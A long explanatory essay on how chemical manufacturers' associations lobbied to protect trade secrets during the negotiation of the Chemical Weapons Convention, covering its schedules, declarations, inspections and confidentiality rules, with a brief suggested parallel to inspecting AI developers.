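# Chemical industry lobbying over confidentiality in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and what AI developers might ask for

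## The Chemical Weapons Convention and what it asks of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. About 40 states negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and it entered into force in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out inspections under the treaty. States have declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations' *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

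OPCW inspectors also visit ordinary commercial factories, such as those that supply makers of pesticides, plastics and paint. The owners had trade secrets to protect, and their trade associations, which supported the ban, negotiated what inspectors could see and take away. A treaty that sent inspectors into the companies training the most capable AI models would create a similar conflict.

### Why the ban reaches civilian factories

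The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but not their manufacture or storage, and the major powers went on making and storing them. Germany developed the nerve agents tabun and sarin before and during the Second World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union built up vast stocks during the Cold War. This history comes from *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper that the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress between the treaty's signature and its ratification. A ban on possession, unlike a ban on use, requires some way to check that nobody is secretly making chemical weapons.

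The chemistry makes that check difficult. Nuclear weapons require a large, specialised and costly industrial base, but making chemical agents takes only commercial equipment that almost any country can buy, and nearly all of the ingredients have lawful uses. The standard example is thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a single reaction step turns into mustard agent, which severely damages the skin, eyes and lungs. Phosgene, a battlefield gas in the First World War, is now produced in very large quantities for industry. Chemists call such substances "dual-use".

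Satellite photographs are little help in identifying a weapons plant, because it looks much like a peaceful chemical plant from outside. The evidence inside may also be ambiguous. Corrosion-resistant reactors and special containment would be suspicious, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a government willing to compromise worker safety could use standard equipment and replace it as it corroded. Inspectors therefore need to take samples as well as look around. Even then, the government could obscure the chemical traces by running a closely related commercial product through the same reactors, such as the pesticide methyl-parathion after sarin.

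The drafters defined a chemical weapon largely by purpose, because a fixed list of forbidden substances would have outlawed useful products and missed new poisons. *Fundamental Provisions*, an explanation from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), describes the test. A toxic chemical or its precursor (an ingredient used to make it) counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes and the types and quantities fit those purposes. The second condition prevents a government from justifying a large stockpile of nerve agent by claiming peaceful intentions.

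In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union and its allies proposed banning all commercial production of methyl-phosphorus compounds, because some nerve agents are made from them. Western states refused, arguing that this interfered too much with peaceful industry. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the eventual solution to a Swedish proposal to sort chemicals by the risk they pose to the treaty and apply different controls to each category. Industry could keep making most of the chemicals but had to accept outside checks.

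### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The risk categories became the treaty's three schedules, or lists of chemicals. Schedule 1 lists warfare agents and their last-stage precursors. According to NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, states deciding whether a chemical belongs there consider whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, or whether its structure and toxicity make it likely to become one. Schedule 2 lists precursors and some toxic chemicals with low to moderate commercial use, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in large volumes. A fourth group covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making warfare agents. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official treaty text, gives each of the four groups its own rules. The thresholds below follow the Office of Technology Assessment's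 summary.

| Group | Examples | Commercial use | Yearly quantity that requires a declaration | Yearly quantity that opens a plant to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sulphur mustard, sarin, VX, ricin | Little or none | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, the pesticide Amiton | Low to moderate | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
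| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, phosphorus trichloride | High | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted compounds, but not pure hydrocarbons or explosives | High | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the compound contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A declaration is a state's report to the OPCW on its relevant chemicals and plants. Companies supply the data to a national authority, which passes them on. Schedule 2 declarations require the most commercial detail: how much of the chemical a site produced, processed, consumed, imported or exported in the past year, and how much it expects to handle in the next. The first declaration covers the previous three years. These duties also apply to companies that use a Schedule 2 chemical without making it, which can include makers of electronics, aircraft parts or photographic film. Schedule 3 declarations cover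 production and trade, while declarations for unlisted chemicals cover only production.

Inspectors then check the declarations against what they find at the plant. Routine inspections of declared sites require no suspicion of wrongdoing. The team examines the production equipment, takes chemical samples and audits records to verify that the plant is not making warfare agents, that its quantities of listed chemicals match its declared needs, and that nobody is diverting them. For most Schedule 2 plants, the OPCW and the host state negotiate a facility agreement, with the owner's help, that specifies in advance which areas, sampling points and records the team can access. The treaty also limits the length and frequency of routine visits.

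A government might cheat at a site it has not declared, so the convention allows challenge inspections. Any member state that suspects another of a violation can request one at any site on the other's territory, public or private, declared or not. The host may use managed access, which lets it shield sensitive items but still requires it to help the inspectors determine whether a violation has occurred.

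Inspectors would rarely visit most plants. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment expected the OPCW to employ 250 to 400 inspectors for more than 25,000 plants worldwide. It also expected the OPCW to spend its first years mostly watching states destroy their old weapons.

### What a chemical company keeps secret

The companies worried most about losing confidential business information. This American legal term covers trade secrets, which are commercially valuable formulas, processes, devices or plans that competitors do not know. It also covers more ordinary data, such as costs, profits, suppliers, customer lists, production schedules and manufacturing capacity. So the yearly output figures that companies must declare may themselves be confidential.

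In much of the chemical industry the secret is not the product. Textbooks and journals give the basic synthesis of most bulk chemicals. A manufacturer competes by making the same molecule a little more cheaply or a little purer than its rivals do, and the advantage may come from details that sound trivial to an outsider:

- a new catalyst that raises the yield of a reaction;
- the exact order and timing with which operators feed ingredients into a reactor;
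- a slight change of temperature or pressure at a key step;
- a way of isolating the product that also recovers the solvent.

Patents protect little of this. US law grants a patent only for something new, useful and non-obvious, and an improvement to a known process may not qualify. If it does, the owner must publish a detailed description, which may help a rival develop a competing process. Some countries also did not protect patents or did not enforce their patent laws. Many American companies regarded a published patent as "a license to steal", according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and kept the information secret instead.

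A trade secret has value only while it stays secret, and the law doesn't protect it against a competitor who discovers it independently. A patent, which requires the inventor to disclose the invention, does give that protection, and in 1993 it lasted 17 years in the United States. A company can sue someone who steals a trade secret, but it has to prove the theft, and often its first warning is a similar product on sale at a lower price. Rohm and Haas, a Philadelphia manufacturer, spent more than five years investigating the theft of a latex paint formula before the evidence led to an Australian competitor. The case had nothing to do with arms control, but it shows how hard it would be to trace a leak back to an inspection.

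Some companies stood to lose more than others if their trade secrets leaked. A new pesticide took about ten years and $25 million to develop and test, and a new drug cost far more. Small custom manufacturers, typically with fewer than 100 employees, might depend on their mastery of a single type of reaction, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought they were perhaps the most vulnerable. Makers of bulk chemicals using mature technology had fewer secrets to protect, but they too could suffer serious losses.

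### A new burden for private industry

Most earlier arms control treaties limited the number of weapons that states deployed and had little effect on private companies. The exceptions were narrow. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors visit a relatively small number of civilian nuclear facilities, and the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, had opened its own voluntarily. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave Soviet inspectors access to two American missile-production plants run by defence contractors.

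The chemical treaty reached much further. It applied the same rules to every member, whether or not it had ever owned a chemical weapon. In the United States alone, early estimates put 200 to 300 plants above the Schedule 2 thresholds, roughly 1,000 above those for Schedule 3, and at least 10,000 in the group making unlisted organic chemicals. American chemical plants were used to inspectors from federal and state agencies, but the treaty's inspectors would work for an international organisation and might include citizens of countries whose companies competed with the plant they were inspecting.

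The industry was also big enough for governments to take its worries seriously. The United States had about 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in the early 1990s, roughly a third of the world's production capacity. They employed 846,400 people in 1991 and shipped products worth $292.3 billion. In 1992 the country had an overall goods trade deficit of $96.3 billion, but a surplus of about $16 billion in chemicals.

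### From the American draft to entry into force

For years, negotiators in Geneva argued more about whether the Soviet Union would admit inspectors at all than about trade secrets. The Soviets and their allies held through the 1970s that each state should mainly police itself, while Western governments wanted inspections that the host could not refuse.

In April 1984 the United States put that demand into a complete draft treaty. Any member could request an inspection of another's government facilities at 48 hours' notice, and the host could not refuse. The draft let hosts refuse inspections of purely private premises, because the US Constitution protects their owners against unreasonable searches. Two years later the United States extended the strict rule to private plants that supplied goods or services to a government. The Soviet Union still complained that the scheme left out too much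 private industry. Many of the draft's provisions nevertheless went into the "rolling text", the working draft of the convention that negotiators began in 1984 and updated as they agreed on parts of it.

Soviet resistance to inspections gave way in stages. In 1982 Moscow accepted regular international checks on the destruction of stockpiles, and in 1984 it agreed to have inspectors permanently present at destruction sites. On 6 August 1987, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze announced in Geneva that Soviet negotiators would now work to make challenge inspections legally binding, with no right of refusal, according to the French text of the meeting's record, the Conference on Disarmament's *Compte rendu définitif de la quatre cent vingt-huitième séance* (1987). The Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* reported the next day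 that Moscow's earlier refusal had been one of the chief obstacles to a total ban. Shevardnadze also invited the delegations to a Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikhany, and representatives of 51 states went there that October.

Bernauer attributes the reversal mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union, though a British proposal to let a challenged state offer alternatives to full access had helped prepare the way. During 1987, the reversal also began to shift the negotiators' attention from military questions to industrial ones, above all how to verify that civilian companies were not making weapons. Bernauer describes this as a dilemma, because states wanted intrusive checks for their security, but those checks could expose companies' proprietary information. Western delegations pressed hardest on the risk to companies, since their private firms had the most to lose.

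Iraq's large-scale use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and its threat to use them again in the Gulf War of 1991, made the negotiations in Geneva more urgent. Negotiators settled their last major disputes, including how to conduct challenge inspections, in early September 1992, and states began signing the convention in Paris in January 1993. It needed 65 ratifications and could not take effect for at least two years. American officials were planning for January 1995, but the treaty did not enter into force until April 1997.

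## How and why the manufacturers' associations entered the talks

American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, which banned only the use of chemical weapons. The United States signed it in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975. In the 1960s, the companies were still promoting higher spending on chemical warfare. By 1990, their main trade association was helping diplomats write a treaty that would open its members' plants to foreign inspectors, and a large manufacturer had refused to sell the Army an ingredient for nerve gas.

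### The reversal in the United States

The Vietnam War badly damaged the industry's reputation. In 1966 and 1967 students held hundreds of demonstrations against campus recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm. Dow, Monsanto and five other companies supplied Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnamese forests and crops. It was contaminated with dioxin, which is highly toxic. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, and Monsanto paid about $83 million of the 1984 settlement.

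Herbicides also delayed American ratification of the Geneva Protocol. The Nixon administration submitted the protocol to the Senate in 1970, but held that it did not cover herbicides or riot control agents such as tear gas. The Foreign Relations Committee was uneasy with that reading and kept the protocol from the Senate floor for more than four years, as the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson recounted in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992).

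Peacetime disasters further damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In the 1970s residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, noticed chemicals oozing through their lawns and an unusual number of birth defects and cancers. Hooker Chemical, a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum, had buried toxic waste there decades earlier. In December 1984 a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, overheated and released gas that killed thousands of people.

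Meanwhile, the Army wanted the industry's help with a new weapon, the binary shell. It carries two chemicals in separate containers, and after firing they mix to form a nerve agent more dangerous than either. In 1982 the Army was looking for a company to make one of these chemicals. It began producing the first binary artillery shells in December 1987, according to Zanders and Remacle (1991), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, the proceedings of a Brussels conference.

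The programme still depended on private suppliers. In 1990 the Army needed thionyl chloride, an ordinary industrial chemical, and American producers refused to sell it. One of them was Occidental Chemical, which belonged to the same parent company as Hooker. The government tried to force Occidental to sell, then gave up. That May the United States offered to stop making binary weapons.

The refusal is better evidence of a change of heart than a public statement would be, because Occidental turned down a sale and risked a fight with the government. But it came late, more than two years after the industry's main association had endorsed the treaty. It probably didn't end the programme by itself, since the government never tried to buy the chemical abroad.

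### The associations start talking to the negotiators

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members accounted for about 90 per cent of American chemical manufacturing, had supported a ban since 1978, but the industry took little part in the negotiations for most of the next decade. Bernauer attributes its late entry to the pace of the talks, which sped up so much in 1986 and 1987 that a treaty suddenly seemed within reach.

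On 12 October 1987, less than ten weeks after Shevardnadze accepted mandatory challenge inspections, CMA's board announced its support for the planned convention. It also urged the US government to protect confidential business information and opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian production. CEFIC, the federation of European chemical industry associations, issued a similar statement on 7 December. The Japan Chemical Industry Association took much the same position.

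CMA gave the work to a group of executives from ten companies. The group's chairman was Will Carpenter, a vice president in the agricultural business of Monsanto, which had just paid the largest share of the Agent Orange settlement. Carpenter was the industry's chief spokesman on chemical weapons and represented CMA in its dealings with the US government during the negotiations.

According to the minutes of a September 1988 board meeting (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1988), Carpenter reported that cooperation with the Canadian, Japanese and European associations had produced agreement in four areas. The group was working on a trial inspection of several American plants and thought it might need more sites to test the procedures. It had also briefed the staffs of both presidential candidates, George Bush and Michael Dukakis. Carpenter said governments might agree on a treaty within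 four years, and they did so almost exactly four years later.

The treaty mattered much less to the board than domestic regulation. The board's agenda allowed 15 minutes for the treaty and 40 for a new federal requirement to report toxic releases. The agenda in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Executive Committee Meeting* (1988) lists "Chemical Warfare" among the topics to discuss only if needed, and the minutes record no discussion of it. Carpenter's group seems to have been fairly free to act as it chose.

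Kyle Olson, a CMA spokesman, made the industry's case to arms control specialists. His article "The Proposed Chemical Weapons Convention: An Industry Perspective" appeared in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* in autumn 1988, and Carpenter's "Completing the Chemical Weapons Convention: An Industry View" followed in March 1992, according to the journal's archive at the Federation of American Scientists. Olson also wrote "The U.S. Chemical Industry Can Live With a Chemical Weapons Convention" for *Arms Control Today* in November 1989. Bernauer recommended that article as a good reflection of the Western industry's views, and its title suggests acceptance more than enthusiasm.

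Carpenter stayed involved after the treaty took effect. He became vice-chairman of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of 20 scientists that first met in September 1998. A year later, he reported in *The First Year of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* that the board wanted its chemical analysis experts to look for the simplest and least intrusive inspection methods that would meet the treaty's requirements.

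The associations coordinated their positions internationally. Industry experts from the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan met in Switzerland in 1987, 1988 and 1989. In the last week of June 1989, CMA, CEFIC and the Canadian, Australian and Japanese associations met in Geneva, first among themselves and then with the national delegations. They also met diplomats through a working group of Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with arms control.

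Governments had their own reasons to encourage these contacts. Few diplomats knew how a chemical plant kept its records or what an inspector could learn from a reactor, and the companies could tell them. Bernauer adds that national parliaments would have to approve the treaty, and talking to the industry early could remove a possible source of opposition.

### The Canberra conference

The largest of these meetings began as an attempt to restrict trade. In late 1988 the United States identified a plant at Rabta in Libya as a chemical weapons factory, and a West German company, Imhausen, soon came under suspicion as its main builder. On 6 March 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, announced that Australia would host a conference of governments and chemical companies on the growing trade in ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons.

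Many developing countries disliked the plan. They regarded export controls as discriminatory, because the controls denied them technology while states with chemical weapons kept their weapons. Other governments saw no need for another conference so soon after one in Paris that January. In June, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, told the Conference on Disarmament that the meeting would instead draw attention to chemical weapons and support the negotiations in Geneva. The Group of 21, a bloc of developing and non-aligned states there, still warned in August against using the meeting to promote export controls.

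The Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons ran from 18 to 22 September 1989, with 66 states attending by Bernauer's count. Libya and Syria boycotted it. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that on 20 September industry representatives issued a joint statement on behalf of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers. Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, said the world's chemical industry had never before "made a statement on anything".

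In the seven-point statement, the producers expressed "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and promised to work with governments for a global ban. They said the only solution was a comprehensive treaty that states could verify, together with the destruction of existing stocks and weapons plants. Like most developing countries, they also wanted the treaty to protect the "free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals" and the transfer of technology.

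The producers had negotiated privately for months before they agreed. The major manufacturers had disagreed over the proposed inspections of private plants. After American, European, Japanese and Australian companies settled their differences, the last holdouts were in the developing world. According to the Los Angeles Times, they feared that a ban would hold back economic development.

The statement did not commit anyone to a particular inspection procedure. Representatives of Iraq and Iran, which had accused each other of using chemical weapons, could join it, and so could European industries with links to Libya's weapons programme. Olson said it placed the makers of civilian chemicals "behind an early conclusion to the treaty". Its value was political, because it made it harder for a government to cite its industry as a reason for delay.

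The American, British, West German, French, Italian, Swiss and Japanese associations also said that they had set up arrangements to monitor their members' sales, or were about to. CMA's voluntary programme covered 175 companies, which would review their export procedures, keep records of sensitive shipments and report suspicious orders to the government, with a hotline for inquiries.

The producers also announced an international industry forum in Geneva. Until then, the contacts had been informal and had mostly involved associations from rich countries. The forum was to include producers from around the world, give negotiators practical advice, and then help put the treaty into effect. In June 1991 the associations set out their demands in a joint paper.

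### European industry and the problem of export controls

Most of the documents on the campaign are American, but the Brussels proceedings include an account of what CEFIC wanted. Bernard Adam, who wrote the chapter on European Community policy, relied mainly on officials and industry contacts who did not want to be quoted. His account is more about export controls than inspections, but it shows a motive that is less visible in the American documents.

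The Rabta affair had pushed the Community to act quickly. On 31 January 1989 the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, asked it to revive a proposal for common export controls, and within three weeks the member states adopted a regulation. Exporters now needed a licence for eight chemicals, and governments had to refuse one if the goods might go into chemical weapons or to a war zone. Countries could add to the list, and by 1990 West Germany controlled 42 chemicals, while Belgium, France and Portugal controlled only nine.

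CEFIC wanted the Geneva treaty concluded as soon as possible and only minimal European rules in the meantime. It opposed adding to the eight chemicals. It also wanted member states to handle the matter through their foreign policy cooperation, where decisions had to be unanimous and any government could veto them, rather than through the European Commission, whose proposals could pass by a qualified majority.

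Adam saw a contradiction in CEFIC's position. It complained that different national rules distorted competition, yet it tried to slow down the common rules that would have removed the differences, because it expected them to be stricter. National industries also had different interests. West German companies already faced the longest list and feared competition from countries with laxer rules, so they pressed for controls across the whole Community. Belgium resisted changes to the regulation, and Adam thought pressure from its industry was probably the reason.

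### Why the industry supported the treaty

The associations' wish to influence rules that were already coming best explains when they became active and what they asked for. Concern for the industry's reputation also discouraged them from opposing the convention openly, and in Europe the prospect of uniform trade rules attracted them too. They could have had all three motives, but each would have led them to behave differently.

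Reputation is the most familiar explanation. Political scientists have argued that companies will support costly rules if doing so repairs their public image and protects long-term profits. American chemical companies fit this pattern, since they went from promoting chemical warfare to opposing it after Agent Orange, Love Canal and Bhopal. Occidental's refusal to supply the Army is also consistent with wanting to avoid another scandal. Adam found that successful European companies generally favoured inspections because they didn't want allegations of dubious exports to damage their reputations.

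The industry later gave a similar account. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper by the International Council of Chemical Associations, the worldwide industry body, for an OPCW review conference in 2008, describes the industry's support as a natural extension of Responsible Care, a voluntary programme under which companies commit to improving their safety and environmental performance. But in the United States, CMA's board endorsed the treaty in October 1987, 11 months before it adopted Responsible Care. The paper also calls the industry's support during the negotiations "full and unconditional", although CMA had requested changes when it endorsed the treaty.

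The board minutes of September 1988 give some reason to doubt that CMA joined the talks mainly to improve its image. Responsible Care came to the board from its Public Perception Committee, under Paul Oreffice of Dow, and the directors unanimously approved it with $250,000 and three staff. Carpenter's group reported separately, and the summary of his report mentions inspections, foreign partners and the election campaigns but not public opinion. At the same meeting the chairman, Robert Forney, expressed satisfaction that CMA had helped stop a clean air bill. An association concerned mainly with its image could have looked responsible more easily by not opposing that bill. But minutes are brief, and the directors may have taken the benefit to their image for granted.

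Reputation also doesn't explain the timing. The Agent Orange settlement and the Bhopal disaster both came in 1984, but CMA's board didn't issue its policy until October 1987. By then the Soviet Union had removed the main obstacle to a treaty, and companies that expected to be inspected regardless had good reason to help write the inspectors' rules.

CMA used this approach explicitly in domestic politics. In September 1988 its executive committee considered a policy on aboveground storage tanks, which Congress wanted to regulate after a large oil spill. The association's basic position was that no new law was needed. Its backup position was that if it later concluded that comprehensive legislation was "inevitable", it could support a bill that dealt properly with its members' concerns. CMA's treaty policy looks much like the backup position, because it supported the ban while trying to limit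 inspections and protect secrets. The tank policy is evidence of how CMA usually worked, but it doesn't prove what the directors were thinking about the treaty.

CMA's earlier support, in 1978, is harder to explain by a wish to shape the rules. Washington and Moscow were discussing a ban then but were not close to agreeing on inspections, so endorsing the goal put almost no burden on the companies.

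The companies also had little weapons business left to lose. The United States made no chemical munitions between 1969 and 1987, so a ban threatened no significant existing sales. That helps explain why the companies did not fight the treaty, but not why they spent years on meetings and trial inspections when they could have ignored the talks. They did have a stake in their civilian business, which inspectors would be visiting.

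Trade gave the companies a more positive reason to want a treaty. Without one, exporters faced a growing number of differing national controls, which is why CEFIC could press for a quick agreement in Geneva while resisting new rules in Brussels. The producers' insistence at Canberra on the free exchange of chemicals also suggests that trade was a motive. In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations was still arguing that controls should apply everywhere, so that no company bore more of the burden than its competitors.

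American companies could expect similar benefits. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that aligning US export controls with the treaty could eventually ease sales to member states that faced strict controls, which would give the industry "a strong incentive to support the treaty". It expected the full change to take several years. Carpenter sat on the study's advisory panel, and Olson and a CMA lawyer reviewed the study, so the Office was well placed to know what the industry wanted.

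The trade argument grew more important once other countries began to ratify. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with states that have not joined, and American companies would have faced those restrictions if the Senate had refused consent. CMA estimated that the restrictions could put $600 million a year at risk, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*. That was a large sum for the companies affected, but about 0.2 per cent of what the American industry had shipped in 1991. The estimate helps explain CMA's campaign for ratification more than its decision to support the negotiations in 1987.

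The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed ratification, described the trade motive more harshly, linking CMA's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. CMA replied that the treaty left American export laws in force and would raise other countries' controls to the American standard. CMA also had a programme for reporting suspicious orders, which counts against the charge, though the programme was voluntary. The associations clearly wanted their competitors to face the same controls as they did.

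## What the associations asked for and how they defended it

When CMA's board endorsed the treaty in 1987, it asked for protection of confidential business information and opposed wider checks on civilian plants. Over the next six years, the request for protection grew into detailed demands about what companies would report, how inspectors would behave inside a plant and who would pay if a secret got out. By June 1991, CMA had dropped its opposition to wider checks and was asking for inspections at many more plants.

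The fullest account of the demands comes from the Office of Technology Assessment, which questioned CMA and other industry representatives in late 1992 and early 1993, after negotiators had finished the treaty text. By then the companies were trying to influence the detailed procedures that a preparatory commission of signatory states was drafting in The Hague, and the law Congress would have to pass to apply the treaty in the United States. Some of the demands on record from 1993 were therefore new, while others repeated what the industry had told negotiators in Geneva.

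The associations' main argument was that inspectors did not need to learn the details of a secret process to establish whether a plant was making weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was clearly right. CMA also insisted that it wanted inspections to work. In a May 1992 letter, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing record, CMA declared its support for "efficient, effective verification methods" and pointed to the trial inspections its members had hosted.

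### Declarations and the danger of combined data

CMA wanted declarations to contain as little information as possible and to leave out the most sensitive kinds. For example, a company would declare its production of a listed chemical within a broad range rather than as an exact figure. Industry representatives also asked the preparatory commission and Congress to require only the information essential for checking compliance. The US Department of Commerce, which drafted declaration forms for American companies, assured a congressional committee that it was requesting nothing beyond what the treaty specifically required. It had revised the forms after field tests and comments from industry, including CMA.

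For CMA's largest members, cost was a minor reason for this demand. They expected no significant increase in staff or expenses, and Carpenter called the extra cost "acceptable". Small custom manufacturers, which make batches to order, had more to complain about. They often cannot predict next year's production, but the treaty would require them to report a significant change of plan five days before it happened.

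The large companies worried more about what a competitor could do with the figures. An annual production total may not qualify as a trade secret. But in July 1992 SRI International, a Californian research institute, completed a study for CMA of the reports that American companies already had to file with federal and state agencies. It concluded that a trained engineer could take data that did not individually deserve protection, combine them with other available information and work out a company's technological secrets.

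A made-up example shows how this could happen. Thiodiglycol, the ink solvent, comes from a reaction between ethylene oxide and hydrogen sulphide. If nothing goes to waste, each tonne of thiodiglycol requires about 0.72 tonnes of ethylene oxide. Suppose that a plant declares an output of 1,000 tonnes, and a competitor learns from a supplier that the plant used 760 tonnes of ethylene oxide to make it. A perfect process would have needed 720 tonnes, so the competitor can calculate the plant's yield:

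720 ÷ 760 ≈ 95 per cent

Together, the output and the purchase reveal the plant's yield, which manufacturers try hard to keep secret, though neither figure looks very revealing by itself. A rival that knows the yield can tell whether its own process is worse and how much it would gain by catching up. Data on the plant's waste or equipment might then suggest how the plant achieves that yield. If the plant had declared only that it made between 500 and 1,500 tonnes, the same purchase would fit any yield from about 47 per cent upwards.

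Inspectors use similar arithmetic to check whether any of the chemical has gone missing. They may compare a plant's consumption of raw materials with its output and shipments. Broad ranges would make that comparison much less useful, unless the inspectors could see the exact figures at the plant.

SRI also found that many chemical companies obtained their competitors' reports under false pretences, by hiring consultants or law firms that did not reveal their clients. Some companies were already collecting the data, so they had good reason to think that someone would try to combine it. The study is weaker evidence that combining the data would reveal a rival's process, because CMA paid for the study and the Office of Technology Assessment reported its conclusion without an example of a process reconstructed this way.

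### What inspectors could see and take away

A visit could reveal things that no declaration would contain. Industry analysts described several ways for this to happen:

- Shipping documents and container labels could identify a plant's suppliers and the purity of its ingredients.
- Dials on a control panel could show the exact temperature and pressure of a reaction.
- Residue from a valve could contain traces of other products that the company made in the same equipment.
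- A chemical engineer who saw both the plant and its piping diagrams could deduce how materials flowed through the process.
- An audit could expose anything from customer lists to process documents.

The associations wanted to settle in advance what inspectors would see at each plant. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reported that the industry strongly supported facility agreements because they could take account of each plant's features. If a plant used a secret catalyst, for instance, the agreement might give inspectors samples of the raw material and the final product but not of the mixture in between, which contained the catalyst. It might also exclude research laboratories, pilot plants and unrelated production lines.

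If inspectors became suspicious, they could ask to go beyond the terms of such an agreement, and the company would have to find some way to satisfy them. It might show them additional records, or cover its sensitive equipment and then walk them through another part of the plant. An agreement could also help inspectors by letting them take random samples from undeclared vessels connected to a declared reactor.

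Facility agreements were expensive to negotiate, and in 1991 Sweden proposed abandoning them and inspecting a wider range of plants instead. Sweden pointed out that this could even help protect secrets, since the treaty organisation would no longer have to store a detailed description of each plant. But Greco thought that without the agreements, the treaty itself would need more detailed rules on confidentiality.

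Companies also wanted advance notice of routine inspections and limits on their length and frequency. *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995), the record of a series of government seminars for chemical companies, says that American negotiators defended the industry's positions on facility agreements, confidential information and limiting intrusiveness.

Advance notice gives a plant time to hide what inspectors don't need to see. Staff can plan a route that avoids unrelated activities, train escorts, remove documents, turn off computers and cover equipment. Sometimes a piece of tape over a gauge is enough. Shorter and less frequent visits give inspectors fewer chances to study the process. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the frequency of visits among the factors that would determine how much information a company lost.

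Visits also cost money and could interrupt production, because inspectors could ask staff to take samples from a running line or start idle equipment. The company that hosted the first American trial inspection put its costs at $10,000, for about 100 hours of work. Industry representatives warned that this figure was unreliable, since a real inspection with foreign inspectors would probably follow different procedures. The Pentagon estimated that large, complex sites doing secret or highly proprietary work might spend $200,000 to $500,000. That range may be too high, because the Pentagon included one-off purchases and probably overestimated the staff required.

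Production records arguably posed the greatest risk of anything an inspector might ask for. Michael Walls, a lawyer at CMA, said companies would need to limit inspectors to records that were essential for verifying compliance. Companies particularly wanted to withhold reaction conditions, yields, the mix of products, and the names of suppliers and customers. If inspectors needed to consult a sensitive document again on a later visit, it could stay at the plant. In the second American trial inspection, at a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore in March 1990, the company installed a locked container for this purpose. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings, piping diagrams or operating procedures.

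The industry similarly asked that inspectors analyse chemical samples at the plant and test only for the presence or absence of chemicals covered by the treaty. In an ordinary laboratory analysis, a gas chromatograph separates a mixture into its components, and a mass spectrometer produces a characteristic pattern for each one, which a computer matches against a library of known substances. The operator could therefore see a company's secret ingredients along with any nerve agent.

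One solution for protecting secrets was a "blinded" instrument, with software that reports only the treaty chemicals it finds and conceals the rest of the data. But the software gives a match as a probability, and an analyst nearly always has to look at the pattern itself before deciding. A blinded instrument would also miss a new agent that wasn't in its library, whereas an analyst who saw the full data might at least become suspicious.

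A less drastic option was to ask for sensitive information only when simpler checks were not enough. Inspectors would first look around and run basic tests, then leave if they found nothing suspicious or audit records if they still had doubts. The Office of Technology Assessment, citing Olson's 1988 article, thought this would protect companies and help the OPCW cover many sites with a small staff.

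### Inspectors, leaks and compensation

Inspectors needed to understand chemical engineering or analytical chemistry, so many would probably come from the industry. The same expertise would make them the people best able to steal a plant's confidential information. Some might hope to return to their old employers, and others might come from countries where the government owned the chemical companies or worked closely with them.

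One remedy was to let each state examine the list of inspectors and reject anyone it distrusted. The Office of Technology Assessment described this as an answer to the companies' worries but did not attribute it to a particular association. Some analysts wanted to bar inspectors from working in private industry for at least five years after leaving the job. Others wanted the OPCW to avoid recruiting from industry and train its own inspectors from scratch.

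According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Convention's Confidentiality Annex was a response to suggestions from the world chemical industry. The annex requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and limits access to confidential information to those who need it for their work.

CMA saw "a reasonable likelihood" that the OPCW could keep companies' secrets under these rules, given the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Western Europe and Japan had worried about trade secrets when that agency began inspections, but by 1993 no member state or plant operator had complained of losing one. Greco found few allegations of misconduct by the agency's staff, none very significant. But he warned that the comparison had limits, because chemical inspections would cover many more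 substances and be more intrusive.

The associations also wanted penalties for leaks. The draft annex of 1991 let the head of the organisation discipline staff and, in serious cases, remove an inspector's immunity from prosecution. Greco thought this part was too vague and wanted it to distinguish between kinds of breach and specify who would deal with each.

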